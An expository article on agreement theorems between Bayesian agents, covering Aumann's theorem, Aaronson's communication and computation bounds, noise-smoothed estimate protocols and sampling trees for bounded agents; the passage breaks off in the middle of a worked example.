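# Agreement between agents with limited computation and noisy or obscured messages

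## How two agents come to agree by exchanging estimates

Two honest people who reason well can still disagree because they have seen different things. Agreement theorems are mathematical results about what happens to such disagreements when the two people talk. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best known of them: ideal reasoners who started from the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing while each is fully aware of the other's opinion. Later authors turned the theorem into a procedure in which the two take turns stating numerical estimates, and showed that they need to exchange surprisingly few. This result assumes that both reasoners compute instantly and that every message arrives intact. People and AI systems need time to work out a message, the message may arrive damaged, and its sender may prefer to be vague. Researchers have studied extensively how much of the ideal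 result still holds under those conditions.

### States, partitions and common knowledge

The ideal agents are Bayesians, who assign a probability to everything and revise these probabilities by conditioning on what they learn. The model has a finite set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. Both agents start with the same prior, which gives the probability of each state before anyone has learned anything (the common prior assumption). What an agent has learned is represented by a knowledge partition, which divides the states into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states in that cell apart. Its posterior for an event is the fraction of the cell's prior probability that lies on states where the event happens.

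Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives a small example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and two agents, here called Alice and Bob. Alice can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Bob can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. They estimate the probability of an event that happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is then 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's posterior because states 1 and 2 lie in the same cell of his partition, and Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in every state. They still disagree, which is possible because Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior. He cannot rule out state 3, where she would be unsure whether it was 1/3 or 1.

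Common knowledge closes that gap. An event is common knowledge when both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that this endless list of conditions reduces to one finite check. The event must hold in every state that can be reached from the true state by a chain of steps, each between two states that at least one of the agents cannot distinguish. In the example, Bob cannot distinguish state 1 from state 3, and Alice cannot distinguish state 3 from state 4. Bob's posterior is 1 in state 4, so it is not common knowledge in state 1 that his posterior is 1/3.

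Aumann's theorem is that if two agents share a prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. In the proof, the set of reachable states is a union of Alice's cells, and her posterior is the same number p in each of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The event therefore takes up a fraction p of each cell, and so of the whole set. The set is also a union of Bob's cells, so by the same reasoning the event takes up a fraction q of it, where q is Bob's posterior. Since p and q are both the fraction of the same set that the event takes up, p = q. The proof holds whatever sort of evidence each agent has.

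Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, proved that when posteriors are only nearly common knowledge, the distance between them stays below a limit that depends on how close they are to being common knowledge. A more basic question is how Alice could know Bob's partition. The standard answer is that a state describes everything, including the agents' minds, so specifying a state includes specifying what Bob knows in it. The assumption of a common prior is harder to defend. Aumann took it from John Harsanyi, who held that agents' probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Agents whose priors do differ need a separate treatment.

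### Announcing estimates in turn

Aumann did not explain how agents' posteriors become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process by which they do. Alice announces her posterior. Bob discards every state in which she would have announced something else, recomputes his own posterior and announces it. Alice then does the same with his announcement, and they continue taking turns. Each informative announcement splits at least one cell of the listener's information partition, which can happen only finitely many times if there are finitely many states. Once the splitting stops, both posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

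In the four-state example, Alice first says 1/2. She would have said this in any state, so Bob learns nothing. Bob says 1/3, which rules out state 4. Alice says 1/2 again, but this time Bob learns from it, because in state 3 she would now have known the state and said 0. Bob rules out state 3 and changes his estimate to 1/2.

So a rational speaker can look stubborn and still be conveying information. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree at the last. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that practically any finite transcript could be the start of such a conversation, given a suitable prior and partitions. In one of their examples, each agent says 1/4 twice, and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is that a rational listener cannot contradict an announced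 0 or 1. An outsider who sees only the transcript therefore has little basis for calling either agent unreasonable.

The same procedure works for any quantity f between 0 and 1. Each agent announces its estimate, which is its expectation of f given what it knows. Economists call this the standard protocol. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a small example in *The Complexity of Agreement*, f(x,y) = (2x + y)/3, where x and y are fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. Alice sees x and Bob sees y. Suppose x = 1 and y = 0, so f is 2/3. Alice uses the average value of y, 1/2, and estimates f as 5/6. Bob uses the average value of x, also 1/2, and estimates f as 1/3.

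| Point in the conversation | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After Alice announces 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| After Bob announces 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Alice would have said 1/6 if x were 0, so her announcement reveals x, and Bob then knows both bits. His reply reveals y. Even rough agreement can require messages in both directions. Here, the gap between their estimates would have stayed at 1/6 if only Alice could speak, however much she said, and at 1/3 if only Bob could.

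### Why a thousand messages are enough

The standard protocol always ends, but counting cell splits only limits the number of messages to the order of the number of states, which can reach 2²ⁿ if Alice and Bob each hold n bits of information. Aaronson expected to prove that some conversations really do take that impractically long, which would have explained why honest, rational people disagree, but he proved the opposite.

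The first step was to settle for approximate agreement. Alice and Bob (ε,δ)-agree when their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over states drawn from their common prior. Exact agreement in every state can require 2n bits, n in each direction. The standard protocol reaches (ε,δ)-agreement within 1/(δε²) messages, whatever f is and however much the agents know.

The proof uses an observation that Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Let A be the estimate Alice announces and B Bob's estimate after hearing it. The average of f over all the states in which Alice would announce a particular value is that value. Bob now knows the state is in this set, and his own information divides the set into pieces. His estimate is the average of f over the piece that contains the state, so the average of B over the whole set equals A. Alice therefore cannot predict whether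 Bob's estimate will be higher or lower than hers. Aaronson points out that ordinary arguments are not like this. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

Now write E[·] for an average over the prior. Since B averages to A wherever A is fixed, E[AB] = E[A²]. Expanding the square then gives

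E[(B − A)²] = E[B²] − 2E[AB] + E[A²] = E[B²] − E[A²].

If Alice and Bob do not yet (ε,δ)-agree, A and B differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, so the left-hand side exceeds δε². The mean square of Bob's estimate is therefore more than δε² higher than that of Alice's. Bob then announces B, and if they still do not agree, the same calculation with the roles swapped shows that the mean square of Alice's next estimate is higher again by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square cannot exceed 1, and the agents must agree within 1/(δε²) messages.

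In the coin-flip example, Alice's opening estimate has a mean square of 13/36 over the four combinations of x and y. Bob's estimate after hearing it has a mean square of 14/36. The difference, 1/36, is the square of the gap of 1/6 that remains between their estimates at that point.

For ε = δ = 0.1, meaning agreement to within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, δε² is 0.001 and the limit is 1,000 messages. In fact 250 are enough, because the mean squared estimate starts no lower than the square of f's average and ends no higher than the average of f². The difference between these bounds is the variance of f, which is at most 1/4 for a quantity between 0 and 1. How the limit scales matters more than the constant. Halving ε quadruples the limit, but doubling what the agents know doesn't change it. In the usual problems of communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties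 must exchange to compute something, approximating a random f of two n-bit strings even to within 1/10 takes on the order of n bits. Alice and Bob need less communication because they only have to agree with each other.

Aaronson's theorem guarantees that the agents agree at some point in the conversation, but a later message can undo the agreement, so it is hard to know when to stop. In his 2004 talk *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson imagined Alice declaring that they agree and are done, and Bob no longer agreeing once he learns that she wants to stop. His solution was to fix a random stopping time in advance, within the first 1/(δε²) messages. The total increase in mean square over the conversation cannot exceed 1, so the chance of disagreement at a randomly chosen moment is at most δ.

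Agreeing once is weaker than agreeing permanently. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study a variant in which the agents announce the action they think best, and they define lasting agreement as the point after which no further announcement could change anything. In one of their games, Alice and Bob each get a number from 1 to k. The two numbers are either equal or one apart, and the task is to say which. The odds are set so that an agent holding 1 or k should guess "equal" and anyone else should guess "different". Usually both start by saying "different". Each then learns only that the other's number is not at an end of the range, which shortens the range by one at each end, and the same thing happens again. Lasting agreement therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to k, although the agents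 could find the answer with two bits if each said whether their number was odd or even. Bedaywi and colleagues note that this does not contradict Aaronson's result, because his agents need to agree only once.

### Two-bit messages

The limit of 1/(δε²) covers the number of messages, but not the number of bits in each or the time an agent needs to compute one. An exact expectation is a real number, so the digits of a single message could in principle encode everything Alice knows.

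Aaronson shortened the messages by adding an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no information of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, since they know everything he does. On each turn, the sender says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. These three options fit into two bits. In the coin-flip example with ε = 0.1, Charlie's estimate starts at 1/2 and Alice's is 5/6, so she sends "high". Bob and Charlie both infer that x = 1, and Charlie's estimate moves to 5/6. Bob's estimate is now 2/3, so he sends "low", which reveals y.

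The proof again tracks mean squared estimates, this time for Alice, Bob and Charlie. If Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, then one of them differs from Charlie's by more than ε/2 with probability at least δ/2. If it is Alice's, her "high" or "low" message moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4, and his mean square rises. If it is Bob's, either his estimate is still far from Charlie's after Alice's message, in which case his reply will move Charlie's estimate, or the distance has shrunk because Bob's or Charlie's estimate has just moved. In the worst of these cases, one of the mean squares rises by δε²/512 for each message Alice sends. None of the three mean squares can exceed 1, so there can be at most 1,536/(δε²) such rises. Counting Bob's replies doubles the bound to 3,072/(δε²) messages.

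The order of growth is the same as before, and people usually have this version in mind when they say that agreement takes about 1/ε² bits. But the constant is much larger. At ε = δ = 0.1, the guarantee is about three million messages, or six million bits, whereas the standard protocol needed a thousand messages of unlimited length. Aaronson says he did not try to make the constant small, and a typical conversation would be far shorter.

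Much less is known about lower bounds. Suppose Alice knows x and Bob knows y, both whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 2ⁿ, and let f be their sum divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If Alice has sent only t bits, Bob can have seen at most 2ᵗ different message histories, and most of them leave a wide range of x possible. Aaronson calculates that the chance of agreeing to within ε is then at most 4ε·2ᵗ. To agree with probability at least 1 − δ, Alice must therefore send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits, and so must Bob. This lower bound is of order log(1/ε), and at ε = δ = 0.1 it is just over one bit from each. The gap between this and the figure of six million mostly reflects how little is known about the amount of communication required.

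Agents who use the standard protocol can need many messages to agree. Aaronson constructed a function f of two strings of plus and minus signs in which each announcement reveals one sign, settling a disagreement of size 2ε and opening another just as large. The conversation then needs on the order of 1/ε² messages, reduced by a logarithmic factor. The constants are weak here too. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, his argument shows only that about 28 messages are needed, while the upper limit is 100,000.

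For the same f, Aaronson found a protocol that needs much less communication, which he called the attenuated protocol. Each agent sends a single batch of 8 ln(2/δ) signs, about 24 when δ = 0.1. The later a sign comes in the batch, the more likely the agent is to replace it with a coin flip. Because the signs become random gradually instead of stopping abruptly, the remaining disagreement consists of many small pieces that tend to cancel. Aaronson left open whether, for some f, every protocol must use a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε.

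### What the agents have agreed on

Two agents can agree without being accurate. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call an agent accurate when its estimate is close to the pooled estimate, the one both agents would hold if they shared everything they knew. In their example of agreement without accuracy, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Both estimate 1/2 before they exchange any messages, so the standard protocol doesn't change their estimates. If they told each other their results, they would know the answer for certain.

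Bedaywi and colleagues give a version in which agents are rewarded for correct answers. Two agents each hold a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the sum, dropping the hundreds digit. The reward for a correct answer is slightly larger when that answer is 0. Each agent knows only its own number, so it considers every answer equally likely and prefers 0. They agree on 0 immediately and never change their answer, although it is correct only one time in a hundred.

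Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regarded such cases as rare, and showed that with probability 1 their procedure leads in one step to the posterior the agents would have reached by pooling their information. That result depends on exact announcements. If no two of Alice's cells give exactly the same posterior, then announcing all its digits identifies her cell and reveals everything she knows. Two-bit messages don't identify her cell. When messages are short, the structure of the information provides a more useful guarantee. Frongillo and colleagues prove that close agreement implies accuracy when the agents' signals are substitutes. This roughly means that learning what Alice knows is worth less to someone who already knows what Bob knows, and it has to hold at every stage of the conversation. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) contains a similar result for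 signals that are independent of each other given the outcome. The two coins meet neither condition, since each is worthless alone but together they determine the outcome.

Another limitation of (ε,δ)-agreement is that the probability of success is an average over the agents' own prior. If that prior is a poor guide to the world, the true state may be one that both agents thought next to impossible, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such a state. In his 2004 talk, Aaronson remarked that it is easy to construct cases where the standard protocol needs order n steps for one particular pair of inputs, and he conjectured that guaranteeing agreement within ε in every state can require order n bits under any protocol. Under his theorem, Alice and Bob can expect, before they start talking, that their estimates will probably end up close.

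None of these counts include the time needed to compute a message. To produce her first estimate, Alice must average f over every state she considers possible. To interpret Bob's reply, she must work out what he would have said in each of those states. Aaronson gives the example of a state described by 10,000 bits. The number of such states has more than three thousand digits, and an agent following the standard protocol exactly would have to deal with them again at every message.

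## What limited computation breaks, and how added noise repairs it

*Posteriors in Limited Time* points out that the time needed to compute a message can be critical in settings such as trading. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold n bits of information, x and y. Bob's reply to Alice's first estimate depends on what he inferred from it, so to interpret the reply she has to work out what he would have inferred in every possible case, and each later message adds another layer of inference. With enough memory, they can avoid redoing this reasoning from the start by each keeping a table of what both would estimate in every case and revising it after each message. But each revision has to cover all 2²ⁿ combinations of x and y, or about a billion billion when n = 30.

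There is probably no efficient general way to work out what a rational agent should believe after hearing from others. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies agents on a network who each have one private clue about whether a statement is true. In every round, each agent tells its neighbours which answer it thinks more likely. The first two rounds are easy to compute, since an agent only has to add up the evidence from its own clue and its neighbours' clues. By the third round the neighbours' announcements depend on one another, and finding the rational answer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In longer conversations it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited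 time. Approximating doesn't help, because it is just as hard to tell whether the probability an agent should give the statement (its posterior) is almost 1 or almost 0. The same group's earlier paper, *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017), had proved NP-hardness, including for agents who announce their whole posterior.

These are worst-case results about networks built to encode logical puzzles. Some special cases are easy, for example when the clues follow a normal distribution and agents reveal their full beliefs. Hązła and colleagues also acknowledge more favourable results for two agents by Robin Hanson and Aaronson, but note that these have caveats too.

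Finding a better protocol is hard too. Even a one-bit message from Alice divides her possible observations into two groups, and the number of ways to do that is exponential in the number of observations. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that if the best protocol for making perfect decisions needs c bits, no efficient algorithm can in general find one that uses fewer than 2ᶜ⁻² bits, unless P = NP. So even when ten bits would be enough, the agents may have no efficient way to find a protocol that uses fewer than 256. Bedaywi and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the best achievable reward, using a number of bits that doesn't depend on how much the agents know. But its running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, which is exponential in n.

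### Disagreement between agents who make errors

Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, introduced the "Bayesian wannabe", an agent that would be a perfect Bayesian if it had enough computing power. Its estimate of a quantity is the ideal Bayesian estimate plus an error. The error can be any size and vary from state to state, and the agent's estimate of a sum need not equal the sum of its estimates of the parts. Hanson requires only that agents be "savvy", meaning they correct for any overall bias they perceive in themselves and understand a few simple consequences of doing so.

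Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5. Over the set of states where this holds, their ideal estimates have the same average, because both average to the mean of the quantity, as in Aumann's proof. Their actual estimates differ by 0.2 everywhere in the set, so their average errors also differ by 0.2. If each believes their own average error is zero, Alice has to conclude that Bob's is −0.2, so they disagree by 0.2 about Bob's average error.

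Hanson's theorem extends this reasoning to agents who are only nearly sure of each other's views. An average error is the same in every state, so private evidence about the world is irrelevant to it. Hanson compares the situation to two people who use different approximations to π, such as 3.14 and 22/7, know that they do, and are unwilling to calculate further. In the published version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), he concludes that such disagreements are not fundamentally due to different information about the world.

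The result shows what savvy agents must be disagreeing about, but not how they can resolve the disagreement. Hanson says that average errors can be extremely difficult to compute, and Aaronson points out that the theorem gives no protocol for agents who agree on every such fixed quantity and also want to agree about f.

### Two permitted operations

Aaronson supplied such a protocol for bounded agents that can evaluate f on any fully specified state and draw random samples from the beliefs either agent would hold before the conversation. Given any string x, they can draw a y with the probability that an Alice holding x would give it, and given any y, they can draw an x from Bob's beliefs in the same way. They have no other access to f or to the prior. Aaronson measures the computation a protocol requires by the number of times the agents use these operations.

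Without these two abilities, Aaronson argues, it is hard to see how the agents could form an opinion even before they started talking. Approximate versions of both are enough, provided greater accuracy doesn't take too much more time. He does not assume that the agents can sample from anyone's beliefs after some messages have arrived, though that is the ability they would most like to have.

Both operations can still require more computation than an agent has. Suppose x is a pair of very large prime numbers and Bob sees only their product. Only one pair fits what he knows, but to sample it he would have to factor the product. An agent in this position has no usable first estimate, and Aaronson's results don't apply to it.

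The more obvious objection is that Alice cannot sample from Bob's beliefs, because they are in his head. Aaronson replies that this restates the question of how Alice knows Bob's knowledge partition, and that the same answer applies. If a complete state specifies what Bob knows in it, there is no particular reason for Alice to be worse than Bob at sampling what he would then consider possible. He adds that people do something similar when they try to guess what someone else is thinking, by imagining how things might be and then how that would look from the other person's position.

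This is a fair reply within the model, but it shifts the difficulty to sampling what the other agent knows. A patient needs a radiologist's training as well as the scan to imagine what the radiologist would conclude from it. If that training counts as part of what the radiologist knows, the patient has to be able to sample it when imagining the state. The assumption that agents can do this is most plausible when they have similar skills and differ only in the facts they have seen.

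### What counts as a good-faith effort

Agreement by itself is too easy for bounded agents. Alice and Bob could both ignore their evidence and always announce 1/3, and they would agree before exchanging a message. If Bob always announced 2/3 instead, with as little justification, no conversation would bring them closer. Aaronson wanted a standard that excluded such behavior, so he required the agents to imitate ideal Bayesians.

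The protocol has to meet two conditions. Ideal Bayesians who follow it must reach (ε,δ)-agreement after a small number of messages, and bounded agents must be able to simulate it with a small amount of computation. To define "simulate", Aaronson imagines a referee with unlimited computing power who knows the true state ω and reads the complete transcript M. The referee applies some test Φ, which gives 1 for "these agents are ideal" and 0 otherwise. The indistinguishability standard with bias ρ is that for every possible test,

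|Pr[Φ(ω, M) = 1 | ideal agents] − Pr[Φ(ω, M) = 1 | bounded agents]| ≤ ρ,

where the probabilities are over states drawn from the common prior and any randomness in the messages. Aaronson suggests that ρ could be as small as 0.00001. The standard is modelled on Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

The agents who always say 1/3 fail, since the referee can compute what ideal agents would have said. The agreement guarantee extends to agents who pass, because the referee can test whether the last two messages are far apart. If that happens to ideal agents with probability at most δ, it happens to bounded agents who pass with probability at most δ + ρ. Bob can't tell from Alice's messages whether she is bounded, since he knows less than the referee does. Telling him would hardly change his replies.

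Aaronson presents the standard as sufficient for honest agreement and leaves open whether a weaker one would be enough. Meeting it also doesn't make bounded agents any better than the ideal ones they imitate, and a perfect simulation would reproduce the ideal agents' poor choices. For any c, Bedaywi and colleagues construct games in which c bits of communication would allow perfect decisions, but ideal agents immediately agree on an action worth at most 2^(−c/2), on a scale where rewards go up to 1. For c = 20, that is at most about a thousandth.

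### The threshold problem

Alice can estimate f with limited computation by drawing K possible strings for Bob from her own beliefs, evaluating f on each and averaging the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the average is off by more than a with probability at most 2exp(−2a²K). She needs about 18,400 samples for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of how long Bob's string is.

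Running the two-bit protocol with sampled estimates can take too long. In this protocol, Alice sends "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above that of the onlooker, Charlie. Sampling works well if her ideal estimate is clearly above or below this threshold. But the number of samples she needs grows with the inverse square of the distance between her ideal estimate and the threshold. If that distance is 2⁻⁵⁰, she needs about 2¹⁰⁰ samples, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion samples a second.

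Aaronson notes that one can choose f and the prior so that Alice's estimate is exponentially close to the threshold in nearly every state, sometimes just above it and sometimes just below. A bounded Alice is then more or less guessing which message to send, and the referee, who can compute the right one, will catch her about half the time. Her wrong guesses can also mislead Bob badly, because he infers what he can from which side of the threshold she is on, and a difference of 2⁻⁵⁰ in her estimate can correspond to a large difference in what she has seen.

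Announcing the estimate in full doesn't help, because an exact expectation has digits that no realistic sample would get right, and the referee would only need to check the last few. Any rule that turns an estimate into a definite message has points where a tiny change in the estimate changes the message.

### Messages with added noise

Aaronson's solution is the smoothed standard protocol, in which every sender, even one with unlimited computing power, adds a little random noise to its estimate. Estimates that are close together then produce messages with nearly the same probabilities, so a small sampling error is hard to detect. Unlike the noise on a bad telephone line, this noise is deliberate, and the listener knows exactly how it is distributed.

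To set up the protocol, the agents choose a number of binary digits b, which must be at least log₂(200/ε), and a noise half-width α between ε/50 and ε/40 that is a whole multiple L of 2⁻ᵇ. For ε = 0.1, 11 binary digits are enough. Estimates are then multiples of 1/2,048, and L = 5 gives α = 5/2,048, or about 0.00244. A turn goes as follows:

1. Alice rounds her current estimate to the nearest multiple of 1/2,048.
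2. She draws a whole number r between −5 and 5, where r = j has probability (5 − |j|)/25.
3. She adds r/2,048 to the rounded estimate and sends the result.
4. Bob updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. He multiplies the weight of each state by the probability that Alice would have sent this message in that state, and then takes his turn in the same way.

The probabilities peak in the middle and fall in a straight line on each side, so Aaronson calls this triangular noise.

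| Offset, in units of 1/2,048 | 0 | +1 or −1 | +2 or −2 | +3 or −3 | +4 or −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each offset | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Suppose Bob considers two states equally likely. Alice's rounded estimate would be 1,000/2,048 in the first and 1,003/2,048 in the second. She sends 1,001/2,048. The noise must then be +1/2,048 in the first state, which has probability 0.16, or −2/2,048 in the second, which has probability 0.12. Bob's probability for the first state becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. Without noise, he would have known which state was true. In the smoothed protocol, messages shift probability between states and rule out only those where Alice's estimate would have been too far from what she sent.

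The noise and rounding together move the message by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too little to hide the sender's opinion.

The agents still reach agreement quickly, and Aaronson proves that 2/(δε²) messages are enough. The proof tracks the estimate C of Charlie, who doesn't see the random numbers that produce the noise. After Alice sends a message, her true estimate A is within 2α of it, because rounding and noise each shift the value she sends by at most α. C is an average of the estimates Alice might have, which are all within 2α of the message, so C is also within 2α of the message and therefore within 4α of A.

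Bob replies, and by the same argument Charlie's new estimate C′ is within 4α of Bob's estimate B. Sending a message teaches the sender nothing about f, so B is still the estimate Bob had before he replied. If A and B differed by more than ε, Charlie's estimate must have moved by more than ε − 8α. Charlie forgets nothing, so the identity used for the standard protocol applies to his successive estimates:

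E[C′²] − E[C²] = E[(C′ − C)²].

As long as the agents don't (ε,δ)-agree, the right-hand side is greater than δ(ε − 8α)². Since α is at most ε/40, the difference ε − 8α is at least 0.8ε, so the mean square of Charlie's estimate rises by more than 0.64δε² with each message. The mean square can't exceed 1, so the agents (ε,δ)-agree within 1/(0.64δε²) messages, which is less than 2/(δε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 2,000 messages, twice as many as for the noiseless protocol. Each message takes 12 bits, one more than rounding alone requires, because noise can push its value slightly below 0 or above 1. The total is at most 24,000 bits, compared with a proven bound of about six million for the two-bit protocol. The difference mainly reflects the loose constants in the two-bit proof.

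*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) later extended the analysis of bounded agents to cases where computation takes more resources for one agent than for the other and their messages are noisy.

### Why the noise is triangular

The proof of agreement uses only the maximum size of the noise, so noise spread evenly between −α and α would also work. The shape of the noise matters for agents with limited computation, who must both send convincing messages and interpret the ones they receive.

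For a sender, the important quantity is how much a small error in the estimate changes the distribution of messages. If a bounded Alice's rounded estimate is off by η, the probability of any set of messages changes by at most η/α. With α = 0.00244, an error of 0.0001 gives the referee an advantage of at most about 4% on that message. Evenly spread noise also limits the change in this way.

The listener's task is harder because, to update his beliefs, Bob needs to know what Alice would have estimated in each state he considers, and if he is bounded he can only approximate this. With evenly spread noise, he should give a state full weight if her estimate there is within α of the message, and no weight otherwise. If her estimate is right at the edge of this range, a tiny error in his approximation can change the weight from full to zero. The listener therefore still faces the threshold problem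 that noise was meant to remove.

With triangular noise, the weight declines gradually as the distance increases. Leaving rounding aside, an error of η in Bob's idea of Alice's estimate changes the weight, relative to its peak, by at most η/α. Over several messages, these errors at most add up. The weight of a state after many messages is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, and changing the factors can't change such a product by more than the sum of the changes. The total error in the weight is therefore at most the sum of the errors in the estimates, divided by α. Aaronson's proof depends on this inequality, which requires the slope of the noise density to be at most on the order of 1/α². Gaussian noise also meets that requirement, though he says it is somewhat harder to analyse.

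The density of uniform noise jumps at its edges, so the inequality fails. Uniform noise might still work in practice, because a message will seldom fall close enough to an edge for a small error to matter. Aaronson says only that, as far as he could tell, it would not work.

Rounding to 11 binary digits is enough for agreement but too coarse for the indistinguishability standard. If Alice's sampling error pushes her estimate across a rounding threshold, the message distribution shifts by a whole step. With L = 5, this changes the probabilities by up to 1/L, or 0.2, which a referee would easily notice over many messages. Making the steps much smaller than the noise fixes this. For 2,000 messages and ρ = 0.01, Aaronson's formula gives 29 binary digits. L is then more than a million, so an error of one step changes the probabilities by less than one in a million.

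Meeting the same target requires an average error of about 10⁻⁸ in a sender's rounded estimates, because errors add up over the conversation. Alice can achieve that for her opening message by sampling directly, which takes a large but finite amount of computation. Her later messages have to take account of everything said so far. Her two operations don't let her do this directly, so Aaronson has her build and store a tree of sampled states.

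### Noise that increases during the conversation

Aaronson also proposed adding noise to save messages, for agents whose computing power is unlimited. In his February 2004 talk, Aaronson still conjectured that the standard protocol was always the best one. His attenuated protocol, in which each agent sends a single batch of signs that become gradually more random, was meant to show otherwise. If Alice's signs are x₁, x₂, … and Bob's are y₁, y₂, …, each +1 or −1 at random, the function he used is

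f = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Alice's first estimate tells Bob x₁, which lets him evaluate x₁y₁, and his reply lets her evaluate y₁x₂. If they stop the standard protocol early, they are left with a gap of 2ε.

Aaronson proposed making the signs gradually less reliable instead of ending the conversation abruptly. In a batch of k signs, each agent replaces the i-th with a coin flip with probability i/k. By his reasoning, a drop of η in the signs' reliability adds an amount proportional to η² to the mean squared gap. An abrupt end is a single drop of 1 and adds 1 unit, while k drops of 1/k add k × 1/k² = 1/k units in total. At δ = 1/2, k is about 11, and the typical gap would fall from 2ε to about 0.6ε. Two messages of about 11 bits would then replace almost 1/ε² messages, however small ε is.

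The published proof of this has a flaw. It calculates both final estimates as though each agent knew the other's true signs and merely gave the later ones less weight. But Alice receives a string in which some of Bob's signs have been replaced by coin flips, half of them wrong, and she can't tell which. Bob has the same problem with hers, and because their errors are independent, terms that cancel in Aaronson's calculation no longer do. When these errors are included, the typical gap at δ = 1/2 is about 5ε, which is worse than if the agents had stopped talking, and it grows as k increases.

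The two-message result therefore still needs a proof. Aaronson also states a version in which one function works for every ε. In that version, the standard protocol needs on the order of 1/ε^(2−γ) messages, for any chosen γ between 0 and 1, while the attenuated protocol needs two messages of order 1/ε bits. He describes the proof as almost identical, so it has the same gap. The gap does not affect his proof that the standard protocol is slow on these functions, but whether adding noise can make agreement faster remains unsettled.

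## Simulating the other agent's reasoning by sampling, and what it costs

To interpret Bob's reply, Alice has to know how likely he would have been to send it for each string he might hold. These probabilities depend on what he would have thought she might know. In Aaronson's solution, each agent samples a hierarchy of possible states before the conversation starts.

### Building and reading the tree

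Alice's sampling tree starts from the string she holds. She draws B strings that Bob might hold, and each of these, combined with her own string, gives a state on the first level. For each of those states, she draws B strings that Bob would think she might hold, given his string in that state. These give the states on the second level. The third level again uses Alice's point of view, but with the strings from the second level in place of her real one. The levels keep alternating until there are R of them, one for each message. Bob builds a similar tree from his own string. The agents don't need to communicate to build the trees, and each tree contains B + B² + … + B^R sampled states.

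Every state in the tree has a weight, which starts at 1. States sampled from Alice's point of view are guesses about Bob, so Alice changes their weights when Bob sends a message. States sampled from Bob's point of view are guesses about her, and she changes their weights after her own messages to keep track of what Bob would have learned from them. If the message is m, the rule for a state s is

new weight of s = old weight of s × max(0, 1 − |m − e(s)|/α),

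where α is the half-width of the smoothing noise and e(s) is the rounded estimate that the sender would have had in state s. The second factor is the probability that triangular noise would turn e(s) into m, scaled so that its highest value is 1. Alice finds e(s) from the states s′ directly below s in the tree:

e(s) = (sum of weight × f over the states s′) / (sum of their weights).

She applies the same formula to the first level to get her own current estimate, then rounds it, adds noise and sends the result. Before any message is sent, estimates are plain averages because all the weights are still 1. Sending message t takes t levels, so R levels are enough for R messages.

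### A small example

Suppose B = 2 and, for simplicity, α = 0.2 with no rounding. (In the real protocol, α is at most ε/40.) Alice has sampled two states, S and T, where f is 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, so her estimate is the average, 0.55. The noise is +0.05, so she sends 0.60.

Bob has sampled two states of his own, U and V. Below each of them are two states that Alice would consider possible.

| Bob's sampled state | f in that state | f in the two states below it | Alice's estimate there | Weight after her message of 0.60 |
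|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.55 | 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75 |
| V | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.15/0.2 = 0.25 |

Before the message, Bob's estimate was 0.65, the plain average of 0.9 and 0.4. Alice's message is more likely under U than under V, so he now gives U a weight of 0.75 and V a weight of 0.25, and his estimate becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. He adds noise of +0.025 and sends 0.80.

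To interpret this reply, Alice needs three levels, or 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sampled states. The table shows the four states on her second level, with the averages she gets from the third.

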